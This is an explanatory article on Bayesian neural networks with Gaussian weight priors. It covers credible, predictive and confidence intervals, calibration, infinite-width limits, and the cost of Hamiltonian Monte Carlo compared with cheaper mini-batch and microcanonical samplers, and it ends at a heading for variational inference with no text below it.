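# Bayesian neural networks with Gaussian weight priors: credible intervals, what they cost and cheaper approximations

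## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what does its credible interval say?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, instead of a single value for each weight as in an ordinary network. Each setting of the weights defines a function from inputs to outputs, so a distribution over weights is also a distribution over functions. When those functions give different outputs for the same input, the prediction is uncertain. The distribution usually starts as a Gaussian prior, in which each weight follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a chosen variance. Bayes' rule then updates the prior on the training data to give the posterior.

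A Bayesian neural network is useful in practice because its predictions come with a range. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that a classifier that assigns 95% probability to the wrong class may go unquestioned, while one that reports high uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in. The range obtained from the posterior is called a credible interval, and it is easy to misinterpret.

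In 1992 MacKay, in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs, and used the same method to choose the penalty on large weights and to compare models. Neal's 1996 book, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples weights from the posterior by simulating a particle moving over its density.

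### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write w for the list of all the weights, f(x, w) for the network's output at input x, and D for the training data, N pairs of an input xᵢ and an observed output yᵢ. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed outputs if the weights were w. In regression the common assumption is that each observation equals the network's output plus normal noise with variance σ², which gives

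log p(D | w) = −(1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + constant.

In classification, the network outputs a probability for each class. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the true labels, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss.

The Gaussian weight prior is p(w) = N(0, s²I), where I is the identity matrix, so the weights are independent and each has variance s². The modeller has to choose s, and practice varies. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, uses a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the much larger ImageNet collection, it uses a Gaussian prior that is far more informative than one centred on zero, because it is centred on the weights of an already trained network and has a standard deviation of 0.05.

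When the weights have a normal prior, the values the network computes need not be normally distributed. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, a 2018 paper, proves that the induced prior on a hidden unit has heavier tails in deeper layers, which makes extreme values more likely there.

Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior, an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights, and nobody can compute it exactly for any but the simplest networks. To predict at a new input, the network averages over the posterior:

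p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighting each by its posterior density. With enough relevant training data, the settings that still have substantial density predict nearly the same thing at an input x. Otherwise, settings that fit the training data equally well may give different predictions at x, which widens the averaged predictive distribution.

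### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

Anyone who has trained a network with weight decay has already used half of this. Take minus the logarithm of the posterior for regression and drop the constants:

(1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + (1/2s²) Σ wⱼ².

Multiplying by 2σ² does not move the minimum and gives the squared error plus λ Σ wⱼ², with λ = σ²/s². The second term is the weight decay penalty, which under plain gradient descent shrinks every weight a little toward zero at each step. The weights that minimise this total have the highest posterior density and are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* gives the same equivalence for classification, with cross-entropy in place of squared error. A tighter prior means stronger decay, so an engineer who tunes the decay setting is tuning the ratio of noise variance to prior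 variance.

Ordinary training discards the width of the posterior around that peak, along with any other peaks. Two data sets can lead to the same MAP estimate even when one provides much more evidence for it, so the trained network doesn't show how strong the evidence was.

### One weight, worked by hand

The smallest case has one weight and no hidden layer, so y = wx + noise. Suppose the prior on w is N(0, 1), the noise variance is 1, and there are four observations, all at x = 1, with an average y of 1.

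For normal distributions, the posterior precision (one over the variance) is the sum of the precisions from the prior and the data. The prior contributes 1 and each of the four observations at x = 1 contributes 1, so the total is 5 and the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean, 0, and the data average, 1, weighted by their precisions: (1 × 0 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.8. The posterior is therefore N(0.8, 0.2), with a standard deviation of 0.45. *Bayesian Simultaneous Credible Bands for Polynomial Regression* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for curves with several coefficients, and this example is the one-coefficient case with the noise variance fixed.

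The MAP estimate is also 0.8, because a normal density peaks at its mean. Ninety-nine observations at x = 1 averaging 0.81 would give nearly the same estimate, but with a posterior standard deviation of 0.10.

At an input x the output wx follows N(0.8x, 0.2x²). From there every interval is a line of arithmetic:

| Quantity | A range for | At x = 1 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% credible interval | the output wx | 0.8 ± 0.88 | 2.4 ± 2.63 |
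| One-sided 95% upper credible bound | the output wx, from above only | 1.54 | 4.61 |
| 95% predictive interval | a new observation y | 0.8 ± 2.15 | 2.4 ± 3.28 |
| 95% confidence interval | the output wx, from least squares with no prior | 1 ± 0.98 | 3 ± 2.94 |

The credible interval is three times as wide at x = 3 as at x = 1, where the data are. People hope for this behaviour, with uncertainty growing away from the data. But the interval shrinks to zero width at x = 0, where there are no data either. That certainty comes entirely from the model, which forces the line through the origin. If the true line has a nonzero intercept, the interval at x = 0 is wrong, and its width doesn't reflect the error.

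The prior matters just as much. If its variance is cut from 1 to 0.1, the same four observations give 0.29 ± 0.52, an interval that no longer includes the data average of 1. If the variance is raised to 100, the result is 1.00 ± 0.98, which matches the confidence interval to two decimals. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) says that a pointwise credible band summarises "posterior belief under the assumed prior and likelihood". The effect of those assumptions is easy to see with one weight but much harder to see with ten million.

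### Credible intervals, predictive intervals and coverage

A 95% credible interval at an input x is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability for f(x, w). The usual version is equal-tailed, with 2.5% of the probability below it and 2.5% above. For example, given the model, the prior and these data, there is a 95% probability that the output at x = 1 lies between −0.08 and 1.68.

A one-sided credible bound puts the whole 5% of excluded probability on one side. It suits problems where only one direction is dangerous, such as the load on a beam. The 95% upper bound is 1.54, which is lower than 1.68, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval. That upper end is a one-sided 97.5% bound, so someone who treats it as a 95% bound is being more cautious than a 95% bound requires.

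Both of these intervals are for the network's output, not for the next measurement. A new measurement also has noise, so its predictive variance is the posterior variance of the output plus the noise variance. At x = 1 this is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, which makes the predictive interval nearly two and a half times as wide as the credible interval.

Those two terms are the standard example of the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove (here the 0.2), and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain (here the noise variance of 1). With 99 observations at x = 1, the epistemic term falls to 0.01 but the noise variance stays at 1, so the half-width of the predictive interval only drops from 2.15 to 1.97. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with repeated ruler measurements of a table, which differ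 slightly each time. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, whose poor performance on cats could be fixed with more cat pictures.

The line between the two depends on the model, though. If the scatter in a sensor's readings follows the room temperature, adding temperature as an input lets the network learn variation it would otherwise treat as noise. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

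A confidence interval comes from frequentist statistics, which treats the weight as a fixed unknown number and only the data as random. In the standard interpretation, given in *Are you sure?* (Reuter and de Franca, 2026), 95% of the intervals that the procedure constructs over many repeated experiments will contain the true value. This share is called the interval's coverage. The 95% in a credible interval instead describes belief about the weight after one data set.

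In the one-weight example, how often the 95% credible interval contains the true weight depends on what that weight is. Suppose someone repeats the four measurements thousands of times and computes the interval each time. If the true weight is 0, about 97% of the intervals contain it. If it is 1, about 95% do. If it is 3, only about 75% do, because the prior pulls every estimate toward zero and 3 is three prior standard deviations away. Averaged over true weights drawn from the prior, the coverage is exactly 95%. A 95% confidence interval, by contrast, has 95% coverage for every true weight.

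The two intervals can differ enough to change a conclusion. With the original four observations, the confidence interval at x = 1 runs from 0.02 to 1.98, so it excludes zero, but the credible interval includes zero.

With enough data, the prior has little effect on a model as simple as polynomial regression. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of priors, their credible bands for this model approach the corresponding confidence bands as the data grow. Under one standard non-informative prior, the two match exactly at any sample size. Whether a neural network's intervals have their stated coverage has to be tested by experiment.

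### A whole curve at once

All the intervals so far are pointwise, meaning that each applies to a single input. If we draw the 95% interval at every input and join the ends, the resulting band generally contains the whole true curve with a posterior probability of less than 95%, because a function drawn from the posterior can lie inside the intervals at most inputs but outside them at a few.

A simultaneous credible band corrects this by being wider. Yang and colleagues centre it on the posterior mean and set its half-width to λ posterior standard deviations, with the same λ at every input. To find λ, they draw many curves from the posterior and record the largest number of standard deviations by which each departs from the mean anywhere in the range. They set λ to the value that 95% of these maxima stay below. The multiplier is 1.96 for a pointwise interval with a normal posterior and usually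 larger for a band. For the one-weight line it stays at 1.96, because a single number determines the whole line, so a line that leaves its interval at one input leaves it at all of them. If the line also has an intercept, covering it at all inputs requires a multiplier of 2.45.

Software does not always make the difference between pointwise intervals and joint bands obvious. In *dsp* (2026), an R package for time series, the default plots show pointwise intervals, and a user who wants the joint band has to call a separate function. A joint band also covers only the inputs it was computed over. *A Semiparametric Bayesian Generalized Linear Mixed Model with a Nonparametric Count Distribution* (2026), an analysis of seizure data, computes joint bands over the days of the follow-up period and notes that they do not extend to the times between those days. For a network that takes images as inputs,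 the set of possible inputs is far too large to search.

Another option is a credible ball, which holds 95% of the posterior's functions within some average distance of the mean function. Because the distance is an average, a function can stay in the ball and still be far from the mean over a narrow range of inputs. *The Bayes Lepski's Method and Credible Bands through Volume of Tubular Neighborhoods* (2017) therefore treats bands as more meaningful than balls.

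### Reading an interval from samples

The output of a real network has no posterior formula like N(0.8x, 0.2x²). A sampling method instead gives a list of weight settings w₁, …, w_M, drawn from the posterior or an approximation to it. To get a 95% credible interval at x, we run the network once with each setting, sort the M outputs, and read off the 2.5% and 97.5% points. For a predictive interval, we add a new random draw of the noise to each output before sorting.

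Twenty samples are too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval, because each end cuts off a 2.5% tail, where samples are scarce. On average, only half a sample out of 20 falls in the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, and the chance that none does is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. The smallest of the 20 falls at the 4.8% point on average, so the range from smallest to largest holds only about 90% of the posterior on average.

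A hundred samples, the number used in the *probly* benchmark, give better estimates of the limits, but still imprecise ones. The standard error of an estimated 2.5% tail probability is √(0.025 × 0.975/100), or 1.6 percentage points, so a limit meant to have 2.5% of the probability beyond it may easily have 1% or 4%. In the one-weight example, the exact lower limit is −0.08, and its estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.12. With 4,000 draws, the number that Yang and colleagues keep from their HMC runs, the standard error of the tail probability falls to 0.25 percentage points. These figures assume independent draws, but successive HMC draws are correlated, and Yang and colleagues keep only every fourth.

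A 95% credible interval can be estimated from fewer samples by taking the mean of the outputs plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. With 20 samples, the standard deviation has a relative error of about 16%, which is tolerable. But the multiplier 1.96 is right only if the posterior for that output is close to normal. A network's posterior may be lopsided or have several peaks, in which case this method fails in the tails. If the samples come from an inaccurate approximation to the posterior, drawing more of them gives a more precise estimate of that approximation but doesn't correct its errors.

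### What an interval on a class probability means

A classifier outputs a probability, so a credible interval on its output is a range of probabilities. Suppose a two-class network turns a score into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and the posterior for the score at some input is N(0.8, 0.2), as before. The equal-tailed 95% interval for the score is −0.08 to 1.68. Because the logistic function is increasing, applying it to these endpoints gives the equal-tailed 95% interval for the class probability, 48% to 84%. The prediction would be the posterior average of the class probability, about 68%.

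The predicted probability that this case belongs to the class is 68%. The 95% credible interval means that, with posterior probability 95%, between 48% and 84% of all cases with exactly these input values belong to the class. Such a frequency makes good sense for patients with the same test results. It is more of an idealisation for a photograph that either shows a cat or doesn't, though it has some meaning where human labellers disagree.

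The average prediction doesn't show which kind of uncertainty produced it. Suppose every posterior sample gives 50% for one input, while for another, half the samples give 2% and half give 98%. The average is 50% for both. For the first input, every sample gives both labels equal probability, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and the interval has no width. For the second, the samples give confident but conflicting predictions, and the interval runs from 2% to 98%.

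A common method measures uncertainty with entropy, a measure of unpredictability that ranges from 0 to 1 bit for two classes. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. The first input has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, while the second has 0.14 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.86 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

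Nobody ever observes a class probability, only labels, so checking such an interval directly is impossible on most data sets. What researchers usually check is calibration: whether, of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts test predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

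where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the number overall. Say a classifier makes 600 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and 400 at 70% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points. Two warnings apply. A classifier that answers 50% to everything on a balanced two-class problem has an ECE of zero and is useless. And the ECE tests the averaged probability alone, so a network can score perfectly with credible intervals that are far too narrow or far too wide.

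### Infinitely wide networks

We can compute exact credible intervals for one kind of Bayesian neural network, the infinitely wide kind. Neal (1994) showed that as a network with Gaussian output weights grows wider, its prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal.

The argument for one hidden layer is short. The output is a bias plus a sum over H hidden units, each contributing its activation h(x) times an output weight. Give the output weights variance s²/H, so that the total does not blow up as units are added. The output at any set of inputs is then a sum of many small, independent contributions, and by the central limit theorem such a sum tends to a normal distribution. All that survives of the network is a covariance function,

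k(x, x′) = s_b² + s² E[h(x) h(x′)],

where s_b² is the prior variance of the bias and the expectation runs over the prior for the weights that feed a hidden unit.

Regression with normal noise then needs only matrix algebra. Let K be the N × N table of covariances between training inputs, kₓ the list of covariances between x and the training inputs, and y the list of observed outputs. The posterior at x is normal with

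mean m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,
variance v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ,

and the 95% credible interval is m(x) ± 1.96 √v(x). For the predictive interval, add σ² to v(x). The one-weight model fits the same formulas with k(x, x′) = xx′, and at x = 1 they return a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, as they should. In classification the likelihood is no longer normal and the closed form goes.

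Williams (1998), in *Computation with Infinite Neural Networks*, derived the covariance function for two common types of hidden unit and noted that, paradoxically, Bayesian prediction may be easier with infinite networks than with finite ones. The formulas are exact only for given noise and prior variances, which in practice have to be estimated. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) fixes the model's parameters at their MAP values before predicting, which saves computation but leaves uncertainty about those values out of the interval.

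Mathematicians extended Neal's result to deep networks about two decades later, according to *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025). The paper also lists three problems with using the infinite-width limit to describe real networks. In the limit, the hidden layers no longer represent features of the data, which is a large part of why people use deep networks. A network with several outputs treats them as independent. The weights of trained deep networks are also dependent and heavy-tailed, unlike independent Gaussian weights. Apollonio and colleagues study a prior that allows both properties and find that the infinite-width posterior becomes a mixture of Gaussians with dependent outputs. For finite-width networks, they describe the posterior of the output as very complicated, especially in deep networks, and use simulation instead.

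## Why can the posterior not be computed exactly, and what does sampling it cost?

The one-weight model had an exact posterior because the log of its density is a quadratic function of w, and the exponential of a quadratic has a known integral. One hidden unit is enough to lose this. Take a network with output v tanh(ux), standard normal priors on u and v, noise variance 1, and a single observation y at x = 1. For any fixed u the output is linear in v, so the integral over v still works out: y follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + tanh²u. That leaves

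p(D) = ∫ N(y; 0, 1 + tanh²u) N(u; 0, 1) du,

where u sits inside a tanh inside a variance, and this integral has no closed form.

A computer can still approximate this integral by summing the integrand over a few dozen values of u, but this becomes infeasible with many weights. Fifty hidden units, each with an input weight and a bias, have 100 inner weights, and a grid with ten values for each has 10¹⁰⁰ points. Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior doesn't help much either, because almost every draw gives a network that fits the data badly, and the average depends on the rare good ones that the draws miss.

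Sampling avoids computing the integral p(D). Because p(D) is the same for every w, it cancels when a sampler compares two weight settings, and it vanishes from the gradient of the log posterior. The sampler needs only the usual training loss with weight decay, which it can compute for any w. It is harder to find the regions that hold most of the posterior probability and visit them in the right proportions.

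### Many peaks

In the network above, the settings (u, v) and (−u, −v) have the same prior density and give the same function, because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). If y = 3, the posterior has two peaks, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The posterior mean of the weights is (0, 0), halfway between the peaks. With those weights, the network outputs zero for every input and fits the observation badly.

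Wider layers have far more of these copies. In a layer of 50 tanh units, we can flip the signs of all the weights into and out of any unit, which gives 2⁵⁰ combinations, and we can reorder the units in 50! ways. Each peak therefore has 50! × 2⁵⁰ versions, about 3.4 × 10⁷⁹, all with the same height and predictions.

A sampler that thoroughly explored only one of these copies would still get the credible intervals for predictions right. The copies do cause trouble for anyone who averages weights or compares them between runs. Peaks that are not copies are a more serious problem, because at those peaks the network fits the training data about equally well but computes a different function. Nobody can list these peaks in advance, so whether a sampler moves between them has to be tested by experiment.

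### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a sample

The particle that HMC simulates has the current weights as its position, and its landscape is low where the posterior density is high. Write L(w) for log p(D | w) + log p(w). To draw a new sample, HMC first gives the particle a random push: a momentum m with one standard normal number for each weight. The total energy is then

H = −L(w) + ½ Σ mⱼ².

Next, the particle moves. The computer can't follow its path exactly, so it takes many short "leapfrog" steps of size Δ, each consisting of three updates:

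m ← m + (Δ/2) ∇L(w)
w ← w + Δ m
m ← m + (Δ/2) ∇L(w)

The last step is to accept or reject the end point of the path. An exact path would keep H constant, so any change in H is numerical error. HMC accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H before − H after)). If it rejects, the particle returns to its starting point, and the old weights count as a sample again. This test corrects the errors of the leapfrog steps, so the samples follow the true posterior if the chain runs long enough.

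The one-weight model, with posterior N(0.8, 0.2), shows the effect of the step size Δ. The gradient of its log posterior is −5(w − 0.8). The particle starts at w = 0.8 with momentum 1 and takes one leapfrog step. With Δ = 0.1, it lands at 0.9, the energy barely changes, and HMC accepts the move with probability 99.97%. With Δ = 0.5, it lands at 1.3 and the acceptance probability is 82%. With Δ = 1, it overshoots to 1.8 and the acceptance probability drops to 4%.

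The cost lies in the gradient:

∇L(w) = Σ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − w/s².

The sum runs over every training example, so each leapfrog step takes a full pass through the data. One pass per step is enough because the gradient at the end of one step is reused at the start of the next. Ordinary training estimates the sum from a small random batch. If HMC did that, the potential energy function would change at every step, the total energy would drift, and the acceptance test, which itself needs the full likelihood, would no longer correct for the drift.

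### Sixty-one million passes through the data

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on modern networks to find out how the posterior behaves, regardless of how much computation it took. Their main image experiment used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They spread the work over 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that each chip had exactly 80.

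Much of the computation comes from their choice of path length. If a weight's distribution is N(0, s²), the particle swings back and forth with period 2πs, and after a quarter of a period its position no longer depends on where it began. They therefore set the path length to πs/2, using the prior's standard deviation for s. They argued that the prior largely determines the scale of the posterior in big networks, and found that most weights did have a posterior spread close to the prior's. With a prior variance of 1/5, the path length is 0.70248. Their step size was 0.00001, so each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour.

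Larger steps would have required less computation but been less accurate. In a test with 50 iterations at each setting, the average acceptance probability was 72% at the chosen step size, 46% at five times that size and 12.5% at fifty times.

They ran three chains from different random starts. Each discarded its first 50 samples as burn-in, the stretch before a chain settles down, and kept the next 240. The total is

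3 × 290 × 70,248 ≈ 61 million passes through the data.

Training a single network in the same study took 500 passes, and training an ensemble of 50 took 25,000. Ordinary training with batches of 80 images also updates the weights 512 times per pass, while HMC updates them once. Even with all three chains running in parallel, drawing 290 samples at an hour each takes 12 days on 512 chips, for a network that is small by current standards. Izmailov and colleagues call HMC impractical for most realistic uses and offer their samples as a reference for judging methods that need less compute.

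### Did the chains reach the whole posterior?

The usual check of a reference's accuracy is R-hat, a statistic that compares the variance of a quantity across all chains pooled with its average variance within a single chain. R-hat is close to 1 if every chain has explored the same distribution, and rises if the chains are stuck in different places, because the pooled variance is then larger.

Izmailov and colleagues found an R-hat below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, and for 98% of those from a second network, which classified film reviews. The threshold is fairly loose, because by their formula, with three chains of 240 samples, an R-hat of 1.1 means the chain averages scatter by a little over a quarter of the standard deviation within a chain.

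The weights mixed less well. Most had a low R-hat, but enough had very large values to show that the chains were sampling from different distributions. Some of this is expected, since two chains in reordered copies of the same peak would have different individual weights but produce the same predictions.

A single chain also appears to travel widely through the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues took three samples from one chain, 50 iterations apart, and plotted the posterior density on the plane through them. The samples lay in what looked like three separate peaks. For the same total computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one. The researchers concluded that the posterior's regions of high density are connected, so a particle can move between quite different functions without crossing a region of low density.

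Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, reanalysed the published samples by counting the images on which all three chains predict the same class. The chains agreed on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test set, but on fewer than 60% of images with some kinds of artificial corruption, where HMC also loses its lead in accuracy. To see how much of the disagreement came from having a limited number of samples, they made imitation chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of the images for every corruption tested. The three real chains therefore differ by much more than the sampling noise within one chain, and a fourth would probably have reached parts of the posterior that the first three missed.

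Resampling treats successive draws as independent, which HMC draws are not, so it may understate the noise. But if the draws are correlated strongly enough for it to understate the noise by much, the chain hasn't explored the posterior, and the reference is no more trustworthy. The HMC reference is good on images like the training data and doubtful on unfamiliar inputs, where people most want a credible interval.

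Even with 720 samples, only about 18 fall beyond each end of a 95% interval. If the acceptance rate stayed near 72%, more than a quarter of the 720 are repeats.

### Sampling with mini-batches

The obvious saving is to estimate the gradient from a mini-batch, as ordinary training does. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, repeats the update

w ← w + (ε/2) ĝ(w) + √ε z,

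where ε is the step size, z is a fresh list of standard normal numbers, and ĝ is the mini-batch estimate of ∇L(w), with the batch's sum scaled up to the size of the full data set. This is nearly the same as training with added noise. A variant with momentum, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), includes friction to drain off the energy that the noisy gradients put in.

Neither method samples from the exact posterior. According to Izmailov and colleagues, this is because both methods skip the accept test and because mini-batch noise changes the distribution that the chain settles into.

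We can work out the size of both effects in the one-weight model. Suppose the four observations are 0, 0, 2 and 2, which average 1 as before, and each step uses one of them at random. With ε = 0.1, the chain settles at the right mean, 0.8, but with a variance of 0.32 instead of 0.20. This gives a 95% credible interval of 0.8 ± 1.11 instead of the true 0.8 ± 0.88. About a quarter of the excess variance comes from the finite step and would remain with full gradients. The mini-batches cause the rest. Cutting ε to 0.01 brings the interval to 0.8 ± 0.90, but the random part of each step is then about a third as large, and the chain needs ten times as many steps to cover the same range.

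In a real network the noise differs from weight to weight and from place to place, so no single formula can correct for it. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) presents a sampler that measures the mini-batch noise and adjusts the particle's mass and friction to compensate. The paper checks the resulting statistics against exact HMC.

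Comparing methods with the HMC reference can help show how much the bias matters for predictions, at least on familiar images. Izmailov and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 for several methods that need less compute. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC pick the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so lower is better.

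| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC with a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

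All the accuracies are somewhat low because the study didn't use data augmentation, the random flips and crops that usually raise accuracy on this data set. The top row is the practical ceiling for agreement, since separate HMC runs agree on only 94% of images. Compared with that ceiling, SGLD does well for the computation it uses. One SGLD chain took 10,000 passes through the data, about a two-thousandth of the computation for an HMC chain.

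Deep ensembles, which train several networks separately and average their predictions, come about as close to HMC as SGLD does, though no sampling theory justifies them. Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles are closer to HMC than SGLD is on total variation, but SGLD is slightly closer in their own figures. Mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent normal distribution to each weight, is the furthest from HMC of the methods meant to approximate the posterior.

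Like the ECE, though, both measures look only at averaged predictions, and the study doesn't report how the widths of the credible intervals compare.

### Starting from trained networks

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, kept the full-data gradients but computed fewer of them. Their method, MILE, first trains about ten networks in the ordinary way, then starts one chain from each, so that every chain begins where networks already perform reasonably well. A chain that starts from random weights can spend a long time in regions where every network is bad, or never leave them.

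The chains then use microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo instead of HMC. In this sampler, the particle moves at constant speed, and the gradient and small random kicks change only its direction. In the limit of tiny steps, the share of its time spent in each region matches that region's posterior probability, whatever the strength of the kicks. HMC lacks this property and needs a fresh random momentum for every sample.

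MILE omits the accept test. Sommer and colleagues argue that in high dimensions the test takes more computation than its benefit justifies. Energy errors build up with the number of weights, and the acceptance rate falls exponentially as they do, so a bigger network needs smaller steps to keep the rate constant. Without the test, a slight reduction in step size makes the leapfrog-type error smaller than the errors from a poor starting point and from having too few samples. MILE therefore tunes the step size to keep energy fluctuations below a target. Omitting the test speeds up sampling but gives up the guarantee of convergence to the exact posterior, which holds only for a chain of unlimited length.

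Each chain runs for a preset 60,000 steps. The first 50,000 are warm-up steps, which tune the step size and the strength of the kicks. The other 10,000 are sampling steps, of which the chain keeps every tenth or hundredth. Each step needs two gradients, so a chain makes 120,000 passes through the data. The 2021 HMC run would not have completed two samples in that many passes.

The main comparison was with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a widely used form of HMC that stops each path when it begins to double back. On neural networks, it ran close to its cap of 1,024 gradients for nearly every sample. This came to about 1.1 million gradients per chain, nine times as many as MILE used. Both samplers started from trained networks, so the difference comes from the sampling alone.

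MILE cut sampling time from the No-U-Turn Sampler's 48 minutes to 5.4 on a data set of bicycle rentals, and from 153 minutes to 19.5 on one of protein structures. It was slightly slower than the No-U-Turn Sampler on the smallest data set, about sailing yachts. On all six regression data sets, MILE's predictions gave held-out observations a higher log density than the No-U-Turn Sampler's did. MILE's sampling took about as long as training the starting networks.

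The networks were small, ranging from 850 to 106,190 weights in the classification tests. The largest was a text classifier built on pretrained word representations. On clothing photographs, sampling a network with 61,706 weights gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the ensemble of trained networks from which sampling started.

These scores can't show whether the design weights the regions of the posterior correctly. If the chains stay near their starting points, the average weights each region by how often training ends there rather than by its posterior probability. The intervals would then leave out a broad region that training seldom finds.

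### Larger networks

MILE still needs the whole data set for every gradient. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) replaced those gradients with mini-batch estimates. The sampler already uses random kicks, and they hoped mini-batch noise could supply them without extra computation. They proved that it can, in the limit of tiny steps, if the noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the chain settles into the wrong distribution.

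They measured the resulting error on test problems with known answers. One was a ten-dimensional normal distribution with very unequal variances, to which they added gradient noise whose strength varied from place to place. Even with tuned step sizes, the variances from SGLD and SGHMC were off by the equivalent of roughly 80%. The new sampler divides each gradient component by a running estimate of that component's noise, which evens out the directions. This reduced the error to about 43%, which is much better but still large. The noise in this test was deliberately severe, and on other problems the remaining error was much smaller.

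A second failure appeared only at scale. On an image network with 428,000 weights, the sampler diverged into useless regions at every step size tested. The remedy is similar to the accept test but takes little computation. The sampler undoes any step whose energy error exceeds the 98th percentile of recent errors, and it adjusts the step size as it runs.

With both repairs, Sommer and colleagues sampled the posteriors of a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer with 22 million weights and a language model with 10.8 million. For the ResNet-18, each of eight chains took 15,000 steps with batches of 512 images, or a few hundred passes through the data. Each of the 2021 HMC chains took 20 million passes on a much smaller network.

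Accuracy was 91.4%, against 90.0% for an ensemble of eight trained networks. An older method, SGLD with a cyclical step size, also reached 91.4%, so the gain over the ensemble seems to come more from sampling itself than from this particular sampler. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains, and they warn that a high score on test data doesn't mean the samples match the posterior. At this size they compared their method with other approximations but not with full-data HMC, so the results are evidence of good predictions but provide little evidence about whether a 95% credible interval from these chains holds 95% of the posterior.

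Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling is now ready for wider use. They have a stake in it, as they helped to develop both microcanonical methods. Their largest examples are from 2025. Paulin and colleagues sampled an image network with 73 million weights, and its negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 was 0.31, compared with 0.56 for a network with weights averaged over training. Duffield and colleagues sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. This made the model much better at recognising unfamiliar text, but slightly worse at predicting English.

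Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling now takes about as long as the training that precedes it, where it once took 10 or 100 times as long. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network on a realistic budget, and that most people cannot sample billions of weights. For very large models, they suggest sampling only a small part of the weights and fixing the rest.

Part of the computational burden has moved from training to prediction, because each new input has to go through every sampled network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction can require up to 1,000 times the computing resources of a single network, even when the work runs in parallel. Storage also grows with the number of samples. The 800 samples of the ResNet-18 take about 36 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, compared with 45 megabytes for one copy.

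They propose compressing the samples into a smaller, well-chosen set after the run. That should work for average predictions, which need few samples. Tail probabilities need more, as they note, so the credible intervals are likely to lose accuracy first.

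## How does variational inference work, and where do its costs come from?

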